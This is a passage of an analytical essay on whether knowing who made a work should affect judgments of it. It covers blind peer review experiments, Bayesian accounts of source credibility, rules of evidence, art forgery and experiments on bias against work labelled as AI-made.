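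In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues tested reviewers more objectively, by inserting eight errors into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found about two errors on average, whether or not they knew who the authors were. But spotting planted errors is only part of a reviewer's job, and we can learn little from it about how well reviewers recognise an important idea. Boudreau notes that the blind reviewers had only about half the odds of recommending rejection, the reverse of what happened at the *American Economic Review*, so hiding names doesn't make reviewers consistently harsher or kinder.

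Two recent conference experiments followed the submissions for years. The published version of the first, the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues mentioned at the beginning, is *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025). It covers 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Each went to at least three reviewers who could see the authors' names and three who couldn't. The two groups agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions.

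Noise, rather than authors' names, could account for much of the disagreement between the named and blind panels. Aczel and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same paper had an average correlation of 0.34. With that level of agreement, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.61 between the average scores of two separate panels of three, even if both use the same procedure. The correlation between the named and blind panels at this conference was only slightly lower, at 0.54. The researchers also found similar instability within each system, so many submissions would have swapped places if the conference had kept the same rules but changed the reviewers.

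Besides favouring senior coauthors and marking down Asian authors, as described earlier, reviewers who saw the names favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists. Male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, and their advantage was larger when names were hidden. Reviewers who couldn't see the names presumably weren't reacting to an author's sex directly, but they may have been responding to topics or wording that men use more often, or to real differences in quality. Some reviewers who saw a woman's name may also have made allowances for it, as the Australian managers seem to have done. But submissions with a higher proportion of male coauthors did worse under blind review than under named review, so hiding names didn't simply favour one sex.

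Neither set of scores predicted the quality of the talks, their attendance or the number of questions. This is a weak test, because only the 108 best-rated submissions became talks, and their scores covered a narrow range. Across all 530 submissions, both sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well.

The second experiment comes from Uchida (2025), *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, a paper on the American Economic Association's 2026 programme. The data came from the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not. Two reviewers of each kind read a two-page summary of each of the 657 submissions and scored it from 1 to 10.

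Reviewers who saw the names scored students' submissions 0.53 points below those of more senior applicants, while blind reviewers scored them 0.18 points below. If the conference had used only named reviews, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students. With only blind reviews, the gap would have been about one percentage point. Applicants from top-20 universities also had a smaller scoring advantage in blind reviews, 0.54 points instead of 0.79, but this difference could have been due to chance. Hiding names had no clear effect on the gap between men and women.

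Students therefore did worse at Cosyne when reviewers could see names, whereas PhD students at the other conference did better. The two fields may treat their students differently. Either way, a conference can't assume that blinding will help the same groups it helped elsewhere.

Uchida then collected each paper's citations and publication record five years later. Blind scores predicted both at least as well as named scores. For most acceptance rates, the data ruled out an average loss of more than five citations for papers chosen blind. A loss of that size would not be trivial, since the average submission had about 26 citations, but there was no sign of one. Blind review would have replaced about 30% of the papers that named review accepted. Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to differences between individual reviewers and the rest to a systematic effect of hiding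 names.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since famous authors may attract them whatever they write. If fame brings citations, seeing the names should have helped reviewers predict them, but reviewers who saw the names did no better than those who didn't. Acceptance to the conference might also have increased a paper's citations, but Uchida compared papers just above and just below the acceptance cutoff and found no clear difference.

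Hiding names did little harm, even though papers from top-20 universities later received about 33 citations on average, against 20 for those from lower-ranked ones. One reason is that blind reviewers also preferred the papers from top universities, so much of the difference was visible in the summaries. Another is that reviewers didn't use names only to predict quality. In a second experiment at the same conference, in 2024, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected of each submission. Much of the students' disadvantage came from doubts about whether they would give an engaging talk, and some came from mistaken beliefs about how good their papers were. Such beliefs did not explain the advantage of top universities, which may have been plain favouritism. These explanations depend on a statistical model and on applying beliefs from 2024 to scores from 2019, so they are less secure than the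 comparison of blind and named reviews.

Conferences can also use staged disclosure, in which reviewers submit a blind review before they learn the authors' names. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers could change their scores after seeing the names. Shah analysed 451 reviews whose writers had not yet seen anyone else's opinion of the paper. The overall score changed in only 32 of these reviews (7.1%), and the changes had almost no relationship to the rank of the authors' institutions.

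Not all of those changes were due to the names. Reviewers who said they already knew the authors changed 5.5% of their scores, while those who had no idea changed 7.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers who kept their scores may have decided that they learned nothing new about the paper from the names, or they may have been reluctant to revise a score they had submitted. To distinguish these explanations, a conference would have to show some reviewers the names before they scored the paper and others only afterwards.

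## Is a speaker's identity evidence about whether an argument is sound?

At the theoretical computer science conference, reviewers rarely changed their scores after learning who had written a paper. They had good reason to change them only if the author's name was still evidence of quality after they had read the paper. The same condition applies to arguments in general.

Someone might argue that every drug that passed a certain safety trial is safe, that a particular drug passed it, and that this drug is therefore safe. This argument is logically valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. (Logical validity is different from the validity of a judgment.) Anyone can check logical validity by reading the argument, so the speaker's identity has no bearing on it.

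A sound argument also needs true premises. Most listeners can't inspect a drug trial, so they have to rely on whoever reports it, and a regulator may deserve more trust than the drug's salesman. If a speaker offers only bare testimony, saying that the drug is safe without giving reasons, the listener has little to assess except the speaker.

Textbooks on critical thinking traditionally warn against judging an argument by its source. The genetic fallacy is to accept or reject a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but this is no reason to doubt the structure, because chemists have tested it since. An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. An argument that smoking causes cancer is no weaker when a smoker makes it. But if a witness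 says she saw the defendant at home, it is fair to point out that the defendant paid her, because the jury has only her word for it.

### How much a source should change a belief

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure the strength of an everyday argument by how much it should change a listener's belief. They use Bayes' theorem, which can be written as

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

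The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If a report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1, and the report should not change how likely anyone thinks the claim is.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, add the chance r that the source is reliable:

P(report if true) = r × P(report if true, from a reliable source) + (1 − r) × P(report if true, from an unreliable source)

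Suppose a reliable source would report a favourable study 90% of the time if a drug were safe and 10% of the time if it weren't, while an unreliable source would report one half the time either way. A listener who starts at 50% and fully trusts the source should move to 90%. A listener who starts at the same point but thinks the source has only a 60% chance of being reliable should move to 74%. If the study were much better, so that a reliable source would report it 99% of the time if the drug were safe and 1% if it weren't, the trusting listener should reach 99% but the doubtful one only about 79%. No study reported by this source could take the doubtful listener above 80%.

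Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason roughly this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues. One was about a drug for which either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and the speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students thought the listener should be more convinced by fifty experiments than by one, and by *Science* than by the email. Together, *Science* and fifty experiments added more than their separate effects combined, as the model predicts.

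In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed an energy drink worked, before and after reading an argument for it. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the argument relied on endorsements from athletes, the watchdog changed beliefs significantly more than the spam email did. When the argument cited laboratory tests and precise figures, or offered almost no evidence, the source made no significant difference.

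Hahn and colleagues regard both results as support for the Bayesian account. The second is a lenient test, because the account allowed source and content to interact in either direction, depending on how convincing the argument was overall. Oddly, the source made no clear difference to the argument with figures, even though the students couldn't check the figures and so had good reason to distrust them in a spam email. The groups of 20 may have been too small to detect a moderate difference, or the students may have mistaken precise numbers for evidence they had verified.

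### When an argument screens off its author

An expert's argument is still worth hearing once we know what the expert believes, but someone who fully understands the argument has much less reason to ask who made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, explains this asymmetry with the idea of screening off, which comes from the study of causation. One fact screens off another if anyone who knows the first learns nothing more about a question from the second.

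His example is a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night. When it is on, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they then learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky treats arguments as a similar chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. For someone who already has the argument, then,

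P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

If a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each assert a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then give equally good technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage, provided the listener can follow the arguments.

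That condition often fails. Suppose 5% of a careful author's arguments contain an error, compared with 30% of a careless author's. A reader checks an argument for errors and finds none. The table gives the chance that the argument contains one anyway.

| Share of errors the reader can catch | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% |
| A quarter | 3.8% | 24.3% |
| Four-fifths | 1.0% | 7.9% |
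| All | 0% | 0% |

A reader can ignore the author completely only if she catches every error. The reviewers in Fiona Godlee's experiment at the *British Medical Journal* found about two of eight planted errors. A reader who caught errors at that rate would still have most of her original reason to prefer a careful author to a careless one, if she knew which was which.

Readers can't check some premises, and careful reading won't reveal that someone invented the data. An argument may also omit counterevidence. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and that an expert may judge a step in an argument using intuitions that took thirty years to develop. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he notes that he found a minor error in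 one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

Sometimes what a speaker leaves out is evidence. If a referee writes only that a student is punctual and polite, a reader may infer that the referee had nothing better to report. In experiments that Hahn and colleagues describe, such faint praise could lower people's opinion of an applicant or leave it unchanged, depending on the referee's expertise. A reader who doesn't know who wrote the letter can't tell how much to infer from what it leaves out.

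In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely give full technical arguments to audiences who can understand them, and that a published argument is often only a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed but said people usually trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the argument. He made an exception for global warming, where there are too many observations for one person to check. A later commenter pointed out that popular cranks often argue better in public than experts do, and that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. Screening off therefore applies well to a mathematician reading a short proof but poorly to the public following a complicated factual dispute.

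### Why hiding evidence looks irrational

If a speaker's name is even slight evidence about whether an argument is sound, a judge who refuses to look at it seems to be discarding information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideally rational person never expects to do worse by looking at evidence before making a decision, provided the evidence takes no resources to obtain.

Good was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose we might bet on a horse called Eclipse. Its probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given everything we know about the race. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, so why should we prefer the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished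 note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) illustrates the proof with a decision about whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Without more evidence, taking it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it.

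If a barometer is available and has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and taking the umbrella is worth 2.8 on average. If it hasn't fallen, the chance is 15% and taking the umbrella is worth −0.4. The best plan is to take the umbrella only if the barometer has fallen. Schurz's figures imply that this happens on 6.25% of days, so the plan is worth 0.0625 × 2.8 = 0.175 on average, compared with 0 for never taking the umbrella.

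In general, if Eₖ are the possible results of looking and Aⱼ are the available acts,

value of looking first = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

value of deciding now = maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of an act weighted by the probabilities. The first line picks the best act separately for each result, while the second has to use one act for all of them. The first can't be smaller, because a person who looks can always do what she would have done anyway. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. By this reasoning, an ideal reviewer loses nothing by seeing an author's name, since she can give it no weight if it deserves none.

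The theorem has exceptions even for rational people. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning who the villain is would spoil the novel, so it makes sense to choose without finding out. The information changes the value of one option, which the proof assumes won't happen.

Blind evaluation depends more on another assumption Schwarz identifies, which is that the person will later update her beliefs correctly and choose the act with the highest expected utility. A reviewer who knows that a famous name will sway her too much can't assume this about herself, so she may rationally prefer not to see the name. Good's theorem also concerns one person deciding what to look at, whereas an editor decides what a reviewer will see, and the reviewer may want to help a friend or punish a rival. The editor can therefore have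 good reason to hide evidence that would be useful to a reviewer with better judgment or motives.

### How badly must a judge misuse a name?

A simple model shows how large the misuse has to be before blinding improves accuracy. Let c be the best estimate of a work's quality from its content alone. Let x be the independent part of the source cue, meaning whatever it indicates that the content doesn't already reveal, measured so that its average is zero. Then

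true quality = c + b\*x + e

verdict with the name = c + bx

verdict without the name = c

where b\* is the weight the cue deserves, b is the weight the judge gives it, and e is whatever neither content nor source reveals. Both verdicts miss e, so it makes no difference to the comparison. The additional average squared error is

with the name: (b − b\*)² × variance of x

without the name: b\*² × variance of x

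Blinding gives the smaller error when (b − b\*)² > b\*², which simplifies to b(b − 2b\*) > 0. If b\* is positive, this happens only when b is more than twice b\*, or when b is negative because the judge counts a good sign as a bad one. The table gives an example for a cue whose correct weight is 0.2.

| Weight the judge gives, b | Added error with the name | Added error without it | More accurate |
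|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Blind |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | Named |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Named |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Blind |

(The errors are multiples of the variance of x.)

A judge with b = 0.3 shows prestige bias, because she gives the name 1.5 times the weight it deserves, but she is still more accurate when she can see the name than when she can't. So an experiment that finds prestige bias doesn't by itself show that blinding would make verdicts more accurate. When reviewers treated the same paper differently under Vernon Smith's name and Sabiou Inoua's, the gap measured the effect of the names, which corresponds to b. It could not measure b\*, which depends on how much the two men's papers usually differ in quality when they look equally good to a reader. If content completely screens off the source, b\* is zero, and giving the name any weight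 makes the verdict worse.

In the two conference experiments that followed submissions for years, blind and named scores predicted later outcomes about equally well. In this model, that would happen if reviewers gave names either almost no weight or about twice the weight they deserved. The second explanation is more plausible at Cosyne, where names clearly affected students' scores, but publication and citations measure quality too imprecisely to show which is right.

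In the model, every judge gives the cue the same weight. If weights vary, their variance adds to the error with the name. Suppose the average weight is 0.3 but judges typically differ from it by 0.2. The added error with the name is then 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and blind verdicts are more accurate even though the average weight is well below the limit. Averaging the verdicts of four independent judges would reduce the 0.04 to 0.01, and the named verdicts would again be more accurate.

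The model also assumes that blinding works completely, that large errors matter much more than small ones, and that judges read the content equally well with or without a name. The last assumption can be wrong. If Asch was right that a name changes what a text means to its readers, showing the name can help judges understand the text. But a famous name can also make a reviewer read less carefully, which would favour hiding it.

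An organiser who knew b\* could do better than either procedure by collecting blind verdicts and adding b\*x to each. Ballantyne and Celniker doubt that anyone could know b\*. In their example, an author's past papers were good 95% of the time and the reviewer is right less often, so trusting the track record would be more accurate than trusting the reviewer's own reading. But published papers give a misleading record because they leave out the ones that journals rejected. Authors also change topics and collaborators, and some lower their standards after a promotion.

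Ballantyne and Celniker conclude that reviewers will never be able to tell when a track record is a proper basis for judging a new paper. That seems too strong as a general claim about evaluation. A journal has records of the papers it rejected and published, and could use them to test whether the quality of authors' past submissions predicts the quality of new ones. Still, an individual reviewer seldom has such data, and her impression of an author's reputation is a poor substitute.

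### Accurate generalisations about groups

A name may reveal a person's sex or ethnicity as well as their reputation. Judges who use sex or ethnicity to predict quality they can't easily observe are practising statistical discrimination, which, unlike plain prejudice, can rest on a true generalisation. The French employers may have been doing this when they made allowances for minority candidates.

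Schurz imagines a factory hiring someone for a woodworking job that requires great strength. Men are stronger on average, so an employer who knows nothing else about the candidates should expect a man to do the job better. If the factory tests each candidate's strength, however, the result screens off sex, because in this example sex affects performance only through strength:

P(qualified, given strength and sex) = P(qualified, given strength)

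This works only if the test is accurate and covers everything that matters for the job. Suppose men average 60 points on strength and women 50, and the test has a reliability of 0.7. A man and a woman both score 65. If scores vary equally within the two groups, the standard estimate of each person's true strength is

group average + reliability × (score − group average)

This gives 63.5 for the man and 60.5 for the woman, although they did equally well. Her high score is more likely to include some luck, because fewer women are that strong. Averaging four such tests would raise the reliability to about 0.9 and reduce the gap from 3 points to about 1.

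Schurz accepts that using sex in this situation raises the average quality of the people hired but makes hiring less fair, which he measures by how often a less competent candidate is preferred to a more competent one. Choosing at random would usually be worse for both quality and fairness, so he recommends gathering more direct evidence. But his measure ignores who is harmed by the mistakes. Under statistical discrimination, they fall mainly on women who are stronger than their group's average would suggest, rather than on all candidates as in a lottery. An employer can also use the test scores and ignore sex, which loses much less accuracy than a lottery.

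The same issue arises when people decide whom to believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in 2007 that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. In the model above, this means setting b equal to b\*. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that this rule is seriously flawed both as a guide to truth and as a moral standard.

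In *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence*, Roush argues that a hearer can wrong a speaker even by using an accurate generalisation, because the hearer is then deciding on the basis of the speaker's identity instead of the speaker's own reliability. Roush still thinks that people who take all their evidence into account will tend to treat speakers more justly. That is plausible when a hearer can find out about a speaker directly, as Schurz's factory can test its candidates, but less reassuring when the hearer has to decide quickly and knows little about the speaker except their group.

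### Keeping evidence from jurors

Courts have hidden relevant evidence from decision-makers for much longer than scientific journals have. Courts expected early English jurors to know the facts already. American jurors now have to rely on what the parties present at trial, and *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes how rules of evidence "blindfold" them to facts that might influence them in ways the law forbids. For example, jurors often don't hear about a defendant's past crimes or about statements made outside court.

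A past burglary may be evidence that a person committed another one, but jurors may give it too much weight, or convict because they think he deserves punishment anyway. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, among other risks, substantially outweighs its value as proof. This rule resembles the condition in the model, where a cue is still worth having if people overuse it a little, but not if they overuse it a lot. In 1827 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for admitting nearly all relevant evidence and instructing jurors how to weigh it. That would be better if people could reliably follow such instructions.

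In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used rules like these to defend epistemic paternalism, which Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, defines as interfering with other people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Goldman argued that withholding relevant evidence from people can be right if it makes them more likely to reach the truth. Some exclusions have other aims. Pritchard, in *Law*, points out that some rules make accurate verdicts less likely, and says the restrictions exist partly to protect innocent people from conviction. A court that excludes a true confession because the police obtained it illegally gives up some accuracy to protect people's rights.

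Blind peer review is usually not paternalism in Joshi's sense. Reviewers know that the journal has removed the names, and they can refuse to take part. The journal also removes the names mainly to benefit authors and readers. But Joshi raises a problem that applies to blinding too. Pieces of evidence interact, so hiding one can lead a person to misjudge others. Suppose two unsigned papers report that a drug works. A reader who doesn't know that both came from the same laboratory may treat them as independent confirmations, although a single fault in the laboratory's equipment could explain both. To hide the names safely, an editor would need to foresee such effects, or tell the reader that the papers share a laboratory without naming it.

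### Taking a moral view on someone's word

It seems reasonable to believe a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it. Many philosophers think it is stranger to decide that eating meat is wrong just because a wise friend says so. If the friend knows more about how farmers treat animals, relying on her for those facts is ordinary testimony. The harder case is pure moral deference, in which the listener already knows the relevant facts but takes someone else's word for what those facts imply morally.

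Alison Hills argued in a 2009 paper that a listener who takes a speaker's word that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Understanding, as Hills describes it, includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. Someone who lacks it may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a moral argument is more useful than a bare verdict, even if the verdict is certain to be correct.

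Sarah McGrath, writing in the same year, treated our discomfort with moral deference as a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and it is unclear why we shouldn't defer to them as we do to doctors. One answer, which McGrath explored in later work, is that we can't easily check who the moral experts are. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but we have no similar independent check on moral judgments. In terms of the model, b\* is very hard to estimate for a moral adviser. This makes it hard to justify choosing any particular weight with confidence, but it doesn't imply that b\* is zero.

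David Enoch defended deference in 2014 with an argument about risk. In a case like one he discusses, a man tends to support his country's wars at first and later decide they were unjustified, while his friend opposes them from the start. Suppose the man's first reaction is wrong 40% of the time and his friend's is wrong 20% of the time. If he has to vote today, following his friend halves the risk of supporting an unjust war. If he insisted on his own judgment, he would put other people in more danger so that he could think for himself.

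The man judges his friend's reliability by his own later opinion, which could also be wrong, or could have shifted because of his friend's influence. But if he rejected all such evidence, he would also have no reason to trust his own moral judgment. Hills and Enoch partly address different questions, since a person can follow someone else's advice when he has to act and keep trying to understand the reasons afterwards.

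The kind of deference Enoch describes requires knowing who gave the advice. A listener who doesn't know the source can still examine the reasons given for a moral verdict and ask whether they apply to other cases. If no reasons are given, he can only compare the verdict with what he already thinks.

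## Is who made a work part of its value?

After the First World War, critics dismissed the pictures of the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. He decided to forge a Vermeer, wait for the same critics to praise it, and then reveal that he had painted it. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes how van Meegeren used badger-hair brushes, ground his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases and worked out how to crack the paint convincingly. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius called the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft", and a Rotterdam museum acquired it. The picture made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and forged more, over a dozen in all, under the names of Vermeer, Terborch and de Hooch.

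One of Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers reached Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him, though later tests on the lead in the paint confirmed his story. The *Emmaus*, another of his forgeries, lost its standing as a masterpiece even though the painting itself had not changed.

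A name can inform or mislead a judge about how good a work is. The *Emmaus*'s fall in reputation suggests that who made a work may also be part of what the judge should assess, in which case a blind judge can't assess the whole work.

### The case for looking only at the surface

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that whether a picture is genuine has nothing to do with its aesthetic merit. In his view, someone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing but wouldn't want a reproduction he couldn't tell apart from it is confused or a snob.

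The philosopher Alfred Lessing largely agreed, but he thought forgeries also lacked originality. As Irvin (2007) explains in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Lessing held that a forgery can be as beautiful as a genuine work, but that a Vermeer painted in the 1930s adds nothing new to the history of art. On this view, the confession destroyed the importance of the *Emmaus* but not its beauty.

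Irvin has two objections to Lessing's link between this fault and an out-of-date style. If Georges Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries in an up-to-date style. And artists such as Komar and Melamid paint openly in old styles without forging anything. Dutton adds that van Meegeren's fakes were original in one sense, since the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes of his figures appear nowhere in Vermeer.

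Koestler's side can explain the collapse well by arguing that the *Emmaus* never deserved its reputation. Irvin reports that art historians now see limp hands and light from inconsistent directions in the forgeries. Dutton calls some of the later ones "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers". These faults were visible before the confession. Perhaps Vermeer's name had raised the critics' opinion, much as Vernon Smith's name raised reviewers' opinion of a finance paper, and the confession merely removed that effect.

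But the critics who found the faults knew they were looking at fakes, so they may have been too harsh. Nobody rated the pictures blind before or after the confession. The case also can't show what a flawless forgery would be worth, since testing that would require surfaces that match exactly.

### Can two identical objects be different works?

Arthur Danto imagined such a case in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981). An exhibition contains a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and a third is a minimalist abstraction. The last is not an artwork, only a thing with red paint on it. Although they look the same, the first tells a story, the second is a joke, and the last is about nothing. Danto's point about pictures is similar to Asch's point that a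 sentence can mean different things when attributed to different people.

Someone who defends judging art by its appearance can accept all this and still say that the canvases are equally good to look at. The philosopher Tomas Kulka generalized this reply by separating aesthetic value, which depends only on what a viewer can see, from artistic value, which depends on a work's place in the history of art. Danto's canvases would then differ in artistic value but not in aesthetic value.

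Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) offers the best answer to this, because it concerns how things look. Walton sorted a work's features by their relation to a category such as painting. A feature is standard if it helps to make something a member of the category, as flatness does for paintings. It is variable if members differ in it, as paintings do in their shapes and colours. It is contra-standard if it counts against membership, as a chair sticking out of the canvas would. Cavedon-Taylor quotes Walton's claim that a work's apparent aesthetic properties depend partly on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard. Viewers take standard features for granted, so they don't fault a painted horse for standing still.

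To show how much this matters, Walton invented a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints the passage. Every guernica has the shapes and colours of Picasso's *Guernica*, moulded into a relief that may be rolling, jagged or stepped. Members of this society would count Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. They would take the screaming figures for granted and notice the flatness, so a picture that looks violent to us might look cold and lifeless to them. Our way of seeing it is correct because Picasso made it as a painting.

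If Walton is right, Kulka's division fails, because what a viewer properly sees already depends on history. Walton restates the view in the later *Aesthetic Properties*, where a picture's serenity or energy is visible only to someone who sees the picture in the right category, and examining the picture alone can't establish which category that is. Learning that a picture is a forgery can matter because it may change which category we think is right.

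This gives the critics a better defence for changing their minds about the *Emmaus*. Irvin compares its deep-set, hollow eyes to those in photographs of 1930s celebrities. Such eyes would be a striking departure in a seventeenth-century painting, but the *Emmaus* dates from 1937, when they were fashionable. Critics at the time seem to have liked them without recognising the fashion, because it was their own. A viewer who learns the date can therefore see the eyes differently, and more accurately, without being a snob.

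This correction requires only the date, however. A viewer who learned that the *Emmaus* was painted in the 1930s could make it without hearing van Meegeren's name. Blind evaluation can supply this kind of information. At the Paris tasting, for example, the judges knew which wines were Chardonnays but not who produced them.

### Art as something a person did

Dutton's own explanation is that every work of art is partly a performance. In his example, a man named Smith is enchanted by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but Smith had been admiring what he took to be the pianist's skill at playing that fast. Dutton thinks a forgery misrepresents an achievement in the same way. Van Meegeren's achievement was to imitate a seventeenth-century style well, which is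 considerable but different from Vermeer's.

The theory explains why some false attributions do little damage. Dutton thinks some decent stanzas by Keats would need no serious reappraisal if they turned out to be Shelley's, because the two poets worked under similar conditions. The theory also covers cases where the work is correctly attributed, such as when a pianist announces an improvisation but plays a piece he prepared in advance.

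Irvin doubts that achievement deserves so large a role. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a small magnifying glass and must remember the rest of the canvas. Critics have noticed that two parts of the picture don't match. When they learn about her eyesight, they may blame her less and admire her more, but the mismatch is still a flaw. Difficulty seems to affect how we judge the painter more than how we judge the painting. Dutton might reply that we can't fully separate these judgments, and for a piano recording he is probably right, since much of the pleasure comes from hearing someone do something hard.

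In 1968, Nelson Goodman considered a viewer who has an original and a copy side by side, knows from laboratory tests which is which, and can see no difference. According to Irvin, Goodman held that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference, because it leads the viewer to look for differences and so trains the eye to find them. His argument does not assume that a forgery is worse than an original.

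Something like this happened after van Meegeren confessed. Once historians could group his pictures separately, they learned to recognise his style. Until then, each accepted fake had joined the known Vermeers and made the next one look more plausible, and historians had credited Vermeer with habits that were van Meegeren's. Irvin concludes that an undetected forgery also distorts people's understanding of genuine works, including works by other artists whom the forger imitated.

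Her argument is a much stronger objection to false labels than to missing ones. A taster who never sees the bottle learns nothing about Burgundy, but she isn't misled about it. Goodman's reasoning supports telling judges the source after they give a verdict, but it gives no strong reason to tell them before.

### Perfect copies and AI labels

In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom reported five experiments on how people value perfect copies. Participants read about an object and an exact duplicate of it, and judged what they were worth. Artworks lost more of their value through duplication than useful objects such as furniture did. Newman and Bloom found support for two explanations, that people treat an original as a unique creative act, which is close to Dutton's view, and that they value an object more if the artist has physically touched it. None of the philosophers' arguments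 supports the second reason, which resembles the value people place on relics. The cases were hypothetical, though, and asking what an object is worth can prompt people to think about the market price as well as the art.

AI allows a more direct test, because experimenters can show people the same picture and change only who they say made it. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments.

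| What people judged | Studies | Effect of learning that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and other visual features | 6 | Small, negative |
| Liking, beauty and emotion | 27 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | Moderate, negative |

Dutton's theory fits the largest effect, since judgments of skill and creativity are partly about the maker. It can't justify the effect on colour, because a picture is no less vivid when a machine made it. People who rated such pictures less vivid were probably letting a general dislike of machine-made pictures affect their ratings, although the evidence comes from only six studies.

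The penalty also varies a good deal. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that it was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan that the studies may exaggerate the reaction, because many of the experiments described AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a tool. Dutton claimed that reference to origins is part of the concept of art. He also expected people's idea of achievement to change with technology, and thought listeners might one day admire the engineer who sped up the Liszt. The weaker penalty among the young could be an early sign of such a change.

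Two recent experiments suggest how much beliefs about who made a work affect its ratings. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025), 92 people rated a set of artworks. Those who believed humans had made them gave an average of 5.12, against 4.47 from those who believed an AI had. The paper reports an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but its own averages and spreads imply about 0.7. In *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), a similar label lowered ratings of interest only from 4.90 to 4.67. Cues about a picture's meaning significantly narrowed the gap in liking. Perhaps viewers who lack such cues rely on the label to decide whether there is any meaning to look for.

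Results for writing are similar. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people (a total from Lewis's *Selling Advice*, 2026). An AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The last experiment used prize-winning short stories by human writers. Telling readers that an AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.39 points, and so did telling them that a person had written it using AI.

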